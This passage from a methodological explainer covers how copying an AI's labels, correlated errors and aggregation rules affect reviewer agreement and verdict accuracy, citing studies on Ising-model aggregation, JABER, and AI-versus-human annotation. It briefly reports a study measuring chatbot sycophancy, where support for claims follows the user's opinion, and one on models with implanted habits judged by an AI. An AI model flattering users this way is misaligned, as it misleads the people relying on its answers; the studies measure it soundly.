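In practice, copying is probably less evenly spread. People are more likely to defer to the AI on findings they can't check, and those may be the same findings for everyone. Suppose all five reviewers copy the AI on the same half of the findings and judge the other half separately. Each is still right 75% of the time on the findings they judge themselves, but five confirmations now multiply the odds that a finding is correct by only about 1.2.

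### Why copying can lower or raise kappa

Copying raises raw agreement, but its effect on kappa depends on what the reviewers are judging. The table compares the 100 findings with a balanced set of items, half truly "yes" and half truly "no". The AI labels the balanced set with 80% accuracy. In both cases, the reviewers are right 70% of the time on their own, and they either never copy or copy half the time.

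| Illustrative calculation | Votes for "yes" or "confirm" | Raw agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, no copying | 62% | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| Findings, copying | 81% | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Balanced set, no copying | 50% | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Balanced set, copying | 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Copying pushes all votes on the findings towards "confirm". This raises the agreement expected by chance more than it raises actual agreement, which leaves little agreement beyond chance for kappa to measure. Copying also narrows the gap between true and false findings. It raises the share of true findings that reviewers confirm from 70% to 85%, and the share of false ones from 30% to 65%, so their votes differ less from one finding to the next.

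In the balanced set, the AI says "yes" to half the items and "no" to the other half. Reviewers who copy it therefore add "yes" votes on some items and "no" votes on others, and the overall share of "yes" votes stays at 50%. The agreement expected by chance doesn't change, so all the copied agreement counts in kappa as agreement beyond chance.

With copying, the majority is right about 83% of the time in either task, down from 84% without it. So a project that shows reviewers the AI's labels could report that kappa had more than doubled while its verdicts had become slightly less accurate. A project that shows them a list of findings could see kappa fall and wrongly conclude that the AI had not influenced anyone. Comparing reviewers who see the AI's output with unassisted reviewers, as most of the anchoring experiments did, avoids this problem.

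The two tasks also differ in how copying affects estimates of reviewers' accuracy. When every item is an AI finding and reviewers copy the AI separately, their votes are still independent given the true answer. Copying only makes them lenient, which Dawid and Skene's model can represent. In the balanced set, an AI error leads several reviewers toward the same wrong answer, so their errors are correlated even given the true answer.

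### What five correlated votes are worth

Reviewers can share errors without copying anyone, for instance because they read the same misleading web page or misunderstand the same technical term. A formula from survey sampling converts their votes into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of reviewers and r is the average correlation between their errors. Five votes count as five independent votes when r = 0, about 1.7 when r = 0.5, and one when r = 1. Adding reviewers can never raise the total above 1/r, which is two when r = 0.5. For the copying reviewers in the balanced set, r is about 0.21, so their five votes count as about 2.7.

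The formula assumes that every pair of reviewers is about equally correlated. If three reviewers always vote together and two judge separately, the average correlation doesn't show this. The formula also describes how much a panel's average vote varies, not how often its majority is right. Suppose five reviewers are each right 70% of the time and r is 0.5. If all five share a single judgment on half the findings and judge the rest separately, the majority is right 77% of the time. If each independently follows the same equally accurate colleague outside the panel on about 71% of findings, the majority is right only 71% of the time.

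The correlation between reviewers' errors, r, is different from their rate of agreement. Two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time agree on about 90% of findings even if their errors are unrelated. Measuring r requires a reference standard to show which votes are errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine language models from seven developers was worth. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and their answers were scored against the majority answer of 100 people per item. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. Independent judges with the same error rates would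 have been right about 94% of the time.

Even when all nine models agreed, which happened on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli calculates that the figure would be about 0.02% if the models' errors were independent. Choosing models from different companies made little difference, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of models from the same company. Asking the models to reason step by step increased the correlation.

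People's judgments may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets. But that calculation draws labels at random from each item's pool of 100, so it accounts for errors caused by ambiguous items but not for errors that particular people share. A real panel of five workers from one platform, who all see the AI's answer, could be much less independent.

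### Building the dependence into the verdict

Suppose three reviewers confirm a finding and two reject it, and each is right 70% of the time. If all five judged independently, and true and false findings are equally common, the finding is 70% likely to be true. But if the three who confirmed always vote alike, their votes count as only one against two, and the probability is only 30%. The best verdict changes from "confirm" to "reject", although each reviewer's accuracy is the same. With the running example's AI, which is right 80% of the time, counting the three votes as one lowers the probability from 90% to 63%, so the project should still confirm.

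Reviewers are seldom exact duplicates, so a project needs a way to represent partial dependence. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a type of model that physicists also apply to magnets. Write v = 1 for a vote to confirm and v = 0 for a vote to reject. For a given true answer, the probability of a set of votes is proportional to

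exp( Σⱼ hⱼvⱼ + Σⱼ﹤ₖ wⱼₖvⱼvₖ )

The number hⱼ measures how inclined reviewer j is to confirm. The coupling wⱼₖ is positive when reviewers j and k confirm together more often than their separate habits would explain, and negative when they do so less often. If every coupling is zero, the votes are conditionally independent.

In the simpler version of the model, the couplings between reviewers are the same for true and false findings, and the best verdict is still a weighted vote, with weights and a threshold that account for the dependence. In the fuller version, the couplings differ, so pairs of votes provide information beyond the individual votes. For example, two reviewers may be misled by the same false findings but judge true ones separately. When both confirm a finding, the rule gives their votes less combined weight than they would otherwise get.

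Balasubramanian and colleagues give an example in which ignoring the couplings between the judges reverses the verdict. Two of three judges tend to vote alike, and the third tends to differ from them. For one pattern of votes, the correct model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 3.8%. A calculation that uses each judge's true error rates but assumes independence gives 96.8%. The example is extreme, since the two similar judges are worse than chance and the pattern would occur on only about one item in 400. It proves that correct error rates aren't enough, but it is little evidence of how often verdicts flip in practice.

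It has been proved that treating reviewers' votes as independent can give wrong answers even in very large panels whose members all beat chance. In an invented example, 90% of reviewers confirm each true finding, except for the one in five that uses a term nearly everyone misreads, which only 10% confirm. False findings get 35% support. A rule that assumes independence will reject the misread findings however many people vote. A rule that accounts for the pattern would accept them, because false findings are never rejected so nearly unanimously.

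To test the method, the researchers had six language models answer yes-or-no questions about relevance, toxicity and the accuracy of summaries. They fitted the models without using the reference answers.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same couplings | Ising model, different couplings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
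| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Kohli is more pessimistic and reports that established methods, including Dawid and Skene's, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would achieve. A method that used the correlations between votes closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another. The two papers used different tasks and mostly different models, and Kohli did not test an Ising model. Their results are compatible, because a better rule can use correlated votes more fully without making them as informative as independent ones.

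Few crowd projects could fit the fuller model. With five reviewers, it has 31 unknowns: 15 for true findings, 15 for false ones, and the AI's precision. Five yes-or-no votes can form 32 patterns, whose frequencies provide only 31 independent values, so none are left to check the model. A sample of 100 findings is also far too small to estimate those frequencies. The experiments above used between 1,000 and 3,000 items, all judged by the same six models. When reviewers come and go, most pairs share too few findings to estimate a coupling between them.

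### Asking for a different kind of evidence

Both approaches start from votes that the project has already collected. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, instead ask what a project should do next when it suspects that reviewers share a bias. Their method starts with a label that may be wrong and chooses among five actions:

- Inspect: ask another reviewer whether the label is right.
- Relabel: get a new answer, which replaces the old one if they differ.
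- Arbitrate: pay for a final decision from a more reliable source.
- Accept the current label.
- Leave the item unresolved.

JABER tracks together whether the label is right and whether a bias is affecting the reviewers. For example, there might be an 80% chance that an AI finding is true and, separately, a 25% chance that reviewers share a bias towards confirming it.

| Illustrative state of affairs | Probability at the start | Chance that a reviewer confirms |
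|---|---|---|
| True, no bias | 60% | 70% |
| True, bias | 20% | 93% |
| False, no bias | 15% | 30% |
| False, bias | 5% | 70% |

Suppose the project keeps asking reviewers and about 70% of them confirm the finding. That rules out a true finding with bias and a false finding without it. The remaining possibilities, a true finding without bias and a false finding with it, predict the same votes. Their ratio therefore stays at 60 to 5, and the probability that the finding is true settles at 92%, however many more reviewers inspect it. If a method doesn't account for the bias, each confirmation raises its estimate of that probability, which approaches 100% even if the finding is false. Yang and colleagues prove both results for their model.

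A new answer can add evidence if the bias affects it differently. Suppose a new reviewer hasn't seen the AI's claim, doesn't share the bias and is right 70% of the time. If they reach the same answer as the AI, the probability that it is correct rises from 92% to 97%. Otherwise, it falls to 84%. But if the bias comes from a misleading web page that the new reviewer also finds, relabelling may be no better than another inspection.

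Estimating separately whether a label is right and whether there is bias can lead to the wrong choice between inspection and relabelling. Yang and colleagues construct two cases, each with a 50% chance that the label is right and a 50% chance of bias. In the first, the label is almost certainly either right without bias or wrong with it. Inspection can't distinguish these possibilities, so relabelling is the best first step. In the second, the label is almost certainly either right with bias or wrong without it. Reviewers would vote very differently in these two situations, so the cheaper inspection is the best first step.

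The method then plans several steps ahead, weighing the price of each action against the penalty for a wrong label or an unresolved item. In simulations with large penalties for errors, it reduced the expected total cost by an average of 4.65% compared with tracking the two unknowns separately, and by 10.05% compared with planning only one step ahead. These gains are modest, and the researchers generated the simulated votes from JABER's own model with known settings. The advantage over separate tracking mostly remained when they gave the method somewhat wrong settings.

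A lower total cost doesn't always mean fewer mistakes. When the researchers reduced the penalty for errors, JABER accepted more wrong labels than separate tracking did in five of six comparisons. Its total cost was still lower because it saved more on reviews than it lost on errors.

### A test with 40 claims

Yang and colleagues also tried JABER on 40 factual claims, using language models for every step. They started with 32 correct labels and eight wrong ones, and gave each claim a background account, which could contain a false premise. The models that inspected and relabelled received the account, but the arbiter looked up evidence without it.

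One claim was that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published that day, so the starting label, "refuted", was correct. But the background account gave the date as September 22. The inspecting model followed the account, and the relabelling model changed the label to "supported". JABER estimated a 76% probability that the new label was right and sent the claim to the arbiter, which restored the correct label.

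| Method | Wrong labels out of 40 | Average cost per claim, including penalties (thousandths of a yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| JABER | 0 | 0.88 |
| Best fixed order of steps, chosen with JABER's model | 0 | 0.88 |
| Tracking correctness and bias separately | 0 | 0.91 |
| Planning one step ahead | 0 | 1.07 |
| Ignoring shared bias | 1 | 2.05 |
| Sending every claim to the arbiter | 0 | 2.64 |

A fixed order of steps with early stopping did exactly as well as JABER, so adapting the order to each answer gave no benefit here. The large increase in loss from ignoring bias comes from a single wrong label, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero. The ranking of methods also depends on the penalty for an error. With lower penalties, JABER's loss was 19% higher than that of tracking the two unknowns separately, and with the error penalty doubled, it was 6% higher than that of the best fixed order.

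The bias was also easier to avoid in the test than it may be in practice, because the researchers planted it and knew that the arbiter would never see the misleading account. People running a review of AI findings may not know what their reviewers have in common, or whether their chosen expert relies on the same source.

### When another review adds information

Another vote to confirm a finding is evidence for it only if reviewers confirm true findings more often than false ones. Copying narrows that gap, and Yang and colleagues found almost no gap in one case. Language models re-examined other models' choices between two chatbot answers, on pairs designed to mislead them. They supported 68.8% of the right choices and 68.5% of the wrong ones, so their support was almost no evidence that a choice was right. However, the second figure is imprecise because only 18 of the choices were wrong.

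In another dataset, the first follow-up review supported correct choices 11 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but the second supported wrong ones 10.5 points more often. Averaging the two reviews would have hidden this reversal. Test questions can reveal one if the project scores each round of review separately.

Spotting an error and correcting it are separate skills. When models rated how relevant passages were to a search, follow-up ratings supported correct labels 17 percentage points more often than wrong ones, but the replacement labels contained more errors than the originals. A project with this problem should use disagreement to decide what to check, and have someone more reliable supply the answer.

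Further votes are sometimes unnecessary because a reliable answer is cheap. On a set of health questions, a model given a passage that supported the right answer was correct 92.5% of the time and cost about as much as an inspection, so JABER's best option was to ask it immediately. When the same model received two conflicting passages, its accuracy was 80%, but JABER's estimate, based on a small calibration sample, was 73%. JABER left every question unresolved, although accepting the model's answers would have been cheaper if each answer cost no more than three inspections.

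A second opinion can change a verdict more when the earlier votes were less independent. Suppose five reviewers confirm a finding, and an expert who is right 95% of the time, working blind, rejects it. In the running example without copying, the finding would still be 94% likely to be true. If all five reviewers had copied the AI on the same half of the findings, the rejection would lower the probability from 82% to 20%.

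## Treating the AI as one of the raters

When an AI labels the same items as a crowd, a project can use the AI's labels in several ways, and the meaning of the resulting numbers depends on which one it chooses.

| What the project does | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Scores the AI against the crowd's verdicts | How often does the AI give the answer that this panel reached? |
| Includes the AI in an agreement coefficient | How consistently does this mixed group of people and AI label the items? |
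| Gives the AI a vote | Does the combined verdict match a reference standard more often than before? |

An AI's rate of agreement with the crowd's verdict can differ from its accuracy because the crowd is sometimes wrong. In the running example of 100 findings, the majority of five reviewers is right 84% of the time. A second AI that is right about every finding will match the panel on only 84 of them. If it is right 90% of the time and its errors are unrelated to the panel's, it will match on about 77. An AI that makes the same mistakes as the panel could match it more often than an AI that is always right.

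### The AI that made the findings

The AI that reported the 100 findings has in effect answered "yes" to all of them. If a project includes it as a sixth rater, its Cohen's kappa with every reviewer is zero, and Fleiss' kappa for the whole group falls from 0.11 to 0.06, even though the reviewers' votes haven't changed.

The AI's vote adds no information either, because it would be the same for every finding. It reflects only the AI's precision, which the Bayes' rule calculation already includes as starting odds of 4 to 1. If the software also treats the AI as a reviewer who is right 80% of the time, the starting odds become 16 to 1. A finding with one confirmation and four rejections then gets a 56% probability of being correct instead of 24%, and the project wrongly accepts it.

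The methods below therefore suit an AI that could have given either answer, such as one that labels every item or one that checks another system's findings.

### What a pooled score can hide

*Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used a Gemini model to count how many of 10,724 transportation papers shared their code or data. To check the model, two people answered the same questions about 96 of the papers. The researchers calculated Cohen's kappa for each pair of raters and Fleiss' kappa for the two people and the model together.

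| Question about the paper | The two people | Person 1 and AI | Person 2 and AI | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is its code public? | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Does it cite available data? | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Does it share a data repository? | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Is it a quantitative study? | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

On data citation, the two people agreed with each other better than either did with the AI. The pooled score of 0.52 doesn't show this, because a pooled score is roughly the average of the pairwise scores, and two of the three pairs here include the AI.

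The published percentages imply that the three raters split on 29 papers. The AI disagreed with both people on 15 of them, one person was alone on nine, and the other was alone on five. If the three raters were interchangeable, the AI would be alone on about ten, and chance would produce 15 or more only about 3% of the time. On this question, the AI agreed with each person less often than the two people agreed with each other, although Ji and colleagues write that its agreement with each person "consistently matched" the agreement between people. The AI also answered "yes" less often than either person (25 papers, compared with 33 and 29). If the people were right, the study's estimate that about 29% of quantitative papers cite available data is probably too low.

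On data repositories, the low pooled score instead comes mostly from person 1, who disagreed with both other raters on six of the eight papers where the raters split. Person 2 and the AI agreed on 94 of the 96 papers. On public code, the AI never disagreed with both people, but the raters split on only three papers, so its high scores there depend on very few cases.

The researchers also ran the AI ten times on the same 96 papers. The pooled kappa for data citation averaged 0.49, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This shows that the AI's answers are stable, but they could still be wrong, because the AI could misread the question the same way every time.

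Adding more people makes a difference between human and AI raters harder to see in the pooled score, because the AI is in a smaller share of the rater pairs. It is in two-thirds of the pairs when there are two people, a third when there are five, and 18% when there are ten. If ten people had an average kappa of 0.67 with one another and 0.41 with the AI, the pooled score would be about 0.62. Reporting the human-human and human-AI figures separately shows the difference.

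### Swapping the AI for a person

A replacement test compares the AI with individual people instead of with a finished verdict. He, Leng and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, measure what happens to a group's agreement when the AI takes somebody's place:

1. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the human group.
2. Replace one person's labels with the AI's, only on the items that person labelled, and recalculate alpha. Do this for each person in turn.
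3. Repeat the calculations on several hundred random resamples of the items, using the same items for the original group and the altered ones.
4. Test whether the change in alpha is smaller than a chosen tolerance.

The last step is an equivalence test. An ordinary significance test checks for a difference, so two raters can seem alike just because the sample is too small to detect one. Passing an equivalence test requires evidence that any difference is small. The AI passed the test for a set of film ratings (p = 0.004) but not for PolitiFact statements (p = 0.155). The second result means the researchers could not show equivalence, but it doesn't prove that the AI and the people differed.

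The AI can pass without giving the same answers as the person it replaced. If that person disagreed with the group on ten political claims and the AI disagrees on ten medical ones, alpha may hardly change.

The test is also easier to pass when people agree poorly. Suppose ten reviewers have an average kappa of 0.30, and someone who votes at random replaces one of them. Only a fifth of the pairs include the random voter, so the average falls to about 0.24, and the random voter would pass with a tolerance of 0.10. Film ratings are a matter of taste, so a pass there is less impressive than one on a task where people usually agree.

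### Holding out one person

The alternative annotator test, which Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror published in 2025, avoids part of this problem by checking the AI's answers against people's. An investigator sets aside one person's answers, combines the other people's, and compares how well that person and the AI each match the combined answers. The investigator repeats this for each person.

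*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) adapted the test for a study of sycophancy, measured as how far a chatbot's support for a factual claim follows the user's apparent opinion. Two AI models read each reply and estimated what someone who meant it would pay for a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true. A price of 70 cents means the reply expresses 70% confidence. Workers on Prolific did the same task, giving 673 ratings of 147 replies.

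A held-out person's ratings correlated at 0.51 with the consensus of the others, compared with 0.72 for the AI models' combined score. When the task was to judge the opinion in the user's message, the correlations were 0.77 for a person and 0.82 for the AI, a difference the researchers call inconclusive.

The comparison slightly favors the AI, because it sets a combination of two models against one person, and averaging reduces random error. As a rough calculation, if people's errors are independent, the average of two people would correlate at about 0.61 with the others, and matching the AI's 0.72 would take about five people. Averaging alone therefore doesn't explain the AI's lead.

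The human score may be low partly because of the format. Botas and colleagues point out that crowd workers don't usually state their beliefs as numerical probabilities. Someone might understand a reply but have little idea whether it deserves 60 cents or 80.

Correlation also ignores a constant error, such as pricing every reply 10 cents too high. When the researchers calculated sycophancy scores from each judge separately, on prompts that gave the chatbot a task, GPT-5.4-mini produced a higher score than Gemini 3 Flash for every chatbot. The gap ranged from 6 to 34 points, on a scale where the leading chatbots scored between 17 and 70, but the rankings hardly changed. The judges are therefore better suited to comparing chatbots than to measuring exactly how sycophantic one is.

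Beating one held-out person also doesn't show that the AI can replace the whole panel. In the running example, a second AI that is right 75% of the time would be more accurate than any single reviewer but less accurate than the majority of five.

### Predicting people is not the same as being right

Suppose most reviewers misread a technical term that decides 20 of 100 findings, and judge the other 80 correctly. An AI that misreads the term in the same way would match their consensus on all 100 findings, while an expert who judges every finding correctly would match it on only 80. The AI would therefore score higher than the expert on a replacement test, even though it is wrong about 20 findings.

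How much this matters depends on what the project is trying to measure. Botas and colleagues wanted to know how much support a competent reader would find in a reply, and ordinary readers' judgments come close to measuring that. But the opinion of most readers doesn't settle whether a dataset holds 30 million pairs.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that human labels shouldn't automatically take priority when people and AI disagree. They drew 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and wrote instructions for a yes-or-no question about each set. Thirteen language models, 165 crowd workers and the three researchers, who were all PhD students, then labelled the texts independently.

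Apart from one older, weaker model, the AI models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The models also disagreed with one another more on the texts that divided the researchers. The crowd workers matched the researchers less well than the models did. When an AI's label differs from a person's, the AI may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the text and instructions may allow both answers. Nakamura and colleagues point out that comparing the two labels can't show which is the case.

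They conclude that little evidence supports preferring careful human labels on quality alone. Their results make it hard to treat every disagreement as an AI error, but the comparison may have been easier for the AI than a typical project. The three researchers did not practise together or discuss difficult cases, so that they had only the information the models had. Human teams that train together usually agree more. GPT-5.5 also helped write the instructions, which may have made them easier for language models to follow, although the main findings held in a smaller test with the original instructions from three studies.

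### Adding the AI's vote to the crowd's

A project needs a reference standard to find out whether an AI's vote helps. He, Huang and colleagues (2024) had one for the experiment they report in *If in a Crowdsourced Data Annotation Pipeline, a GPT-4*, which they ran in August and September 2023. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the accuracy figures are outdated, but the experiment shows how much the result can depend on the aggregation rule.

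The researchers recruited 415 Mechanical Turk workers to label 3,177 pieces of text from the abstracts of 200 biomedical papers as background, purpose, method, finding or "other". Each worker used one of two interfaces, and each piece got 20 labels through each. The researchers combined the labels with eight aggregation rules, including majority vote, Dawid-Skene, GLAD and MACE. A biomedical expert who had helped design the categories provided the reference labels.

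| Source of the labels | Match with the expert |
|---|---|
| Crowd, majority vote | 44–48%, depending on the interface |
| Crowd, best combination of interface, rule and filtering | 81.5% |
| GPT-4 alone | 83.6% |
| GPT-4 as an extra worker, best two rules | 87.0% and 87.5% |
| A computer science PhD student who knew the categories well | 85.9% |

The crowd's best result came from a version of Dawid-Skene that estimates a single accuracy for each worker, and it also depended on filtering. After each batch, the researchers checked the workers who looked least reliable, barred those who did poor work, and later discarded all their submissions. With the same interface and rule but no filtering, accuracy was only 51.7%.

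He and colleagues then added GPT-4's answers as if they came from one more worker. Only two of the eight rules, single-accuracy Dawid-Skene and MACE, did better than GPT-4 alone, and only with one of the interfaces. In a majority vote, GPT-4 has one vote among as many as 21, however accurate it is. Both successful rules can give GPT-4 far more weight than they give a typical worker. Most workers matched the expert only 20–30% of the time.

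The crowd could still help because it was better at recognising findings, while GPT-4 was better at the other four categories. When GPT-4 labelled something a finding, it was right 98% of the time, but it missed 22% of the findings. Workers who recognised some of the missed findings could correct GPT-4's labels.

A project without reference labels could not have known which rules would work. The researchers tried many combinations, and the highest of many results tends to drop on new data. With six of the eight rules, a project would have paid for the crowd and got labels no better than GPT-4's own. The crowd cost about $17 per abstract for both interfaces together, compared with about 61 cents for ten runs of GPT-4.

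*Observational Equivalence* used newer models and also found that they matched trained readers better than crowd workers did. But it evaluated the models and the crowd workers separately, so it doesn't show whether adding crowd votes to a current model's vote would still raise accuracy.

### People and AI models checking an AI judge

AI models can also act as raters when a project checks another AI. In the study of models with implanted habits, four people and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, checked an AI judge's decisions without seeing them. Kutsyk and Zieliński report the judge's agreement with each kind of rater. On whether a model's description of itself matched its implanted habit, Cohen's kappa was:

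- 0.31 with the majority of the three volunteers
- 0.61 with the first author
- 0.56 with Claude Opus 5
- 0.41 with GPT-5.6 Sol
- 0.53 with the majority of all six raters.

The range behind the combined figure is again wide. The volunteers labelled only 100 of the 173 descriptions, so on the other 73 the two AI raters could outvote the only human rater, the first author, who had helped to design the study. Including the AI raters made no difference to the headline result, because the majority of the human raters also gave a kappa of 0.53. However, the human majority on those 73 descriptions was just the first author's label.

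The first author and the two AI raters agreed with one another more closely (0.64 to 0.66) than any of them did with the judge. The researchers take this as a sign that the judge made systematic errors. That is plausible, but the three may also have applied the written guidelines similarly to one another and differently from the volunteers.

In a separate task, the raters looked at 36 descriptions that the judge had accepted as matching the implanted habit. Human raters rejected the description in 36% of their decisions, and AI raters did so in 14% of theirs.

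| Rater | Descriptions rejected | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First author | 10 of 36 | 28% |
| One volunteer | 8 of 14 | 57% |
| One AI rater | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| The other AI rater | 8 of 36 | 22% |

There is too little data to conclude that AI raters are more lenient towards an AI judge than people are. The author and the stricter AI rater differed by only two descriptions, while the two AI raters differed by six. The volunteer raised the human average rejection rate considerably, but rated only 14 descriptions, so the 95% confidence interval for that person's rejection rate runs from about 33% to 79%. Those 14 may also have been harder than average.

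The choice of raters also affected one of the study's main claims. The study compared a new method for getting models to describe their habits with an older one. According to the AI judge, the older method produced invented habits about twice as often. After correction with the AI raters' answers, the ratio was 1.6, and with the volunteers' answers it was 1.3. All the raters favoured the new method, but relying only on AI raters would have given a larger improvement than the volunteers' answers support.

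### Crowd workers who use AI without saying so

Workers can also make an AI one of the raters without the organizers' knowledge, by pasting the question into a chatbot and submitting its answer. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) looked for signs of this in written answers to seven online surveys. Four of the surveys ran in 2021, before ChatGPT's release, and three in 2023 and 2024.

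The researchers asked language models whether each survey answer was AI-generated. GPT-3.5 Turbo flagged an average of 6.2% of answers in the older surveys and 30.6% in the newer ones. The researchers treat the flags in the older surveys as false alarms. GPT-4 flagged 42% of answers in the older surveys and 54% in the newer ones, so most of what it flagged may have been human writing. If each of the four models tested caught every AI-written answer and had the same false-alarm rate in both periods, the share of AI-written answers in the newer surveys would be between 20% and 32%, depending on the model.

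Those assumptions are doubtful, because GPT-3.5 Turbo's false-alarm rate ranged from 1% to 14% even among the older surveys. The surveys also covered different subjects and recruited people in different places. A stricter method compared workers' answers with answers the researchers generated, and flagged only very close matches. It flagged 0.2% in the older surveys and 2.1% in the newer ones. Both methods found an increase, but the evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of its size.

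Zhang and colleagues studied written answers. Unlike those, a vote to confirm or reject a finding leaves no text to examine. People who do short voting tasks may also use chatbots more or less often than people who answer surveys.

If the chatbot tends to agree with the AI that made the findings, its votes distort a review just as copying does. Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers would not prevent this if they can get the same answer from a chatbot.

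Workers' undeclared use of AI would also make an AI seem more similar to human raters in the comparisons above. If workers match a model's answers 60% of the time on their own, and 30% of them submit that model's answers instead, measured human-AI agreement rises to 72%. A replacement test would then partly compare the AI with itself. One precaution is to include test questions that popular chatbots are known to get wrong. Workers who repeatedly give the chatbots' wrong answers may be using one, though some people will make the same mistakes unaided.

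## How to read disagreement among reviewers

Suppose three of five reviewers confirm the dataset finding from the first section and two reject it. The two may have clicked without reading, failed to find the documentation, or decided that a typing slip doesn't count as a mistake. A project can stop using a careless reviewer, but if the instructions are vague, it has to rewrite them, because new reviewers will split in the same way. The count is three to two in every case, so the project needs other information to identify the cause.

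### Seven causes of a split vote

| Cause | Observation that would identify it |
|---|---|
| Carelessness | A reviewer answers the same finding differently the second time and misses easy test questions |
| Missing expertise | A reviewer gets easy test questions right but specialist ones wrong |
| Vague instructions | Written reasons reveal that reviewers answered different questions, and the split shrinks after rewording |
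| Different thresholds | One reviewer confirms everything another confirms, and more besides |
| An ambiguous item | Experts working blind also split, and each side can defend its answer |
| Different values | The split follows reviewer groups and remains when everyone has the same facts and instructions |
| Unequal reliance on the AI | Reviewers differ when they see the AI's answer but not when they work blind |

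Reviewers can disagree for several reasons at once. Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, that the same text can be clear under one set of instructions and ambiguous under another.

Repeat votes help measure carelessness. Xu and Jurgens cite research on four language tasks in which people gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. Two people with identical views who were each that inconsistent would also disagree on about 25% of yes-or-no questions. In the running example, two reviewers disagree on 42% of findings. If each also contradicted themselves on 25%, lasting differences between them would explain the other 17 percentage points. Inconsistency isn't always carelessness, though, because people who don't know enough to judge a finding may guess, and their guesses will vary. This is why the easy test questions are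 needed.

When two reviewers disagree because one has a stricter threshold, the stricter reviewer's findings should mostly be among the other's. In *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), two trained annotators searched 50 news articles for passages that might trigger cognitive biases in readers. One found negativity bias in 24 articles and the other in 11. The researchers attribute this to different thresholds, and their kappa of 0.47 supports them, because with those totals it can only be that high if all 11 of the stricter annotator's articles are among the other's 24. For the "bandwagon effect", an appeal to popularity, the annotators marked three and four articles and agreed on 45 of the 50, so they had only one marked article in common. Examples of borderline cases might bring the two thresholds for negativity bias together, but the annotators may need a clearer definition of the bandwagon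 effect.

Written reasons can help separate mistakes from defensible differences. In *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators judged whether the second sentence in each of 500 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and gave a reason for each answer. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's answers and reasons under blind conditions. An answer that its own annotator rejected on review was probably a mistake. Some disagreement remained among the answers that passed review. Those that passed self-review averaged 1.50 different labels per pair, and those that passed review by the other annotators averaged 1.28. Self-review also has limits. Of 153 rejected "neutral" answers, the other annotators alone rejected 92. The annotators who gave those answers may have missed their own mistakes, or the others may have dismissed a reasonable minority view.

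*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to estimate how much each source of disagreement contributed. The odds that an annotator would disagree with the consensus roughly doubled when an item was one standard deviation harder than average, but were only about a third higher when the annotator was one standard deviation more inclined to disagree. Four annotators are too few to estimate the second effect precisely.

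Chew and colleagues found that the odds of departing from the consensus were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. This figure is partly circular because they used patterns in the annotations to decide which items were ambiguous. Yet annotators were less likely to reject their own answers to ambiguous items later, which suggests that many departures were considered judgments. Chew and colleagues also propose checking who accepts whose reasons. Items that give everybody trouble are hard, while pairs of annotators who regularly accept each other's reasons but not other people's probably share an interpretation.

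Whether a reviewer's background matters depends on the task. Xu and Jurgens report that gender, race, age and politics can influence judgments of hate speech and toxicity, but don't consistently explain why people differ on tasks such as rating word similarity. They also warn against predicting an individual's votes from group membership. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes a statistical model that estimates which individuals are unreliable while allowing groups to have different answers, so it doesn't count every minority answer as an error.

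Groups of reviewers can disagree because they differ in knowledge as well as in values. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers, describes a study of Twitter posts from vulnerable populations in Chicago. Community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student annotators did. The community members may have recognised references that the students missed, or they may have cared more about protecting their neighbours. Explaining the references to the students and asking them to review the posts again would help to distinguish these explanations.

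Reviewers also need to work without the AI before anyone can tell whether some rely on it more than others. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with Prolific workers on decisions about tutoring. When they saw only the AI's label and it was wrong, tutors answered wrongly 66% of the time and Prolific workers 75.5%. Without AI suggestions, the two groups did not differ significantly. Both groups made fewer mistakes without the AI on the questions it had gotten wrong, but they still made some, so a wrong answer that matches the AI's isn't always a sign of reliance.

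Unanimous votes can mislead too. According to Munir and colleagues, crowd workers often report that organisers disapprove of subjective answers and refuse to pay for work that departs from instructions. If a project pays only for votes that match the majority, reviewers have a reason to guess how others will vote. Their agreement could then hide any of the causes of disagreement in the table.

### Comparing blind and assisted votes

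The table compares votes on a finding before and after reviewers see the AI's answer. In a blind vote, "confirm" means the reviewer reached the AI's answer without seeing it.

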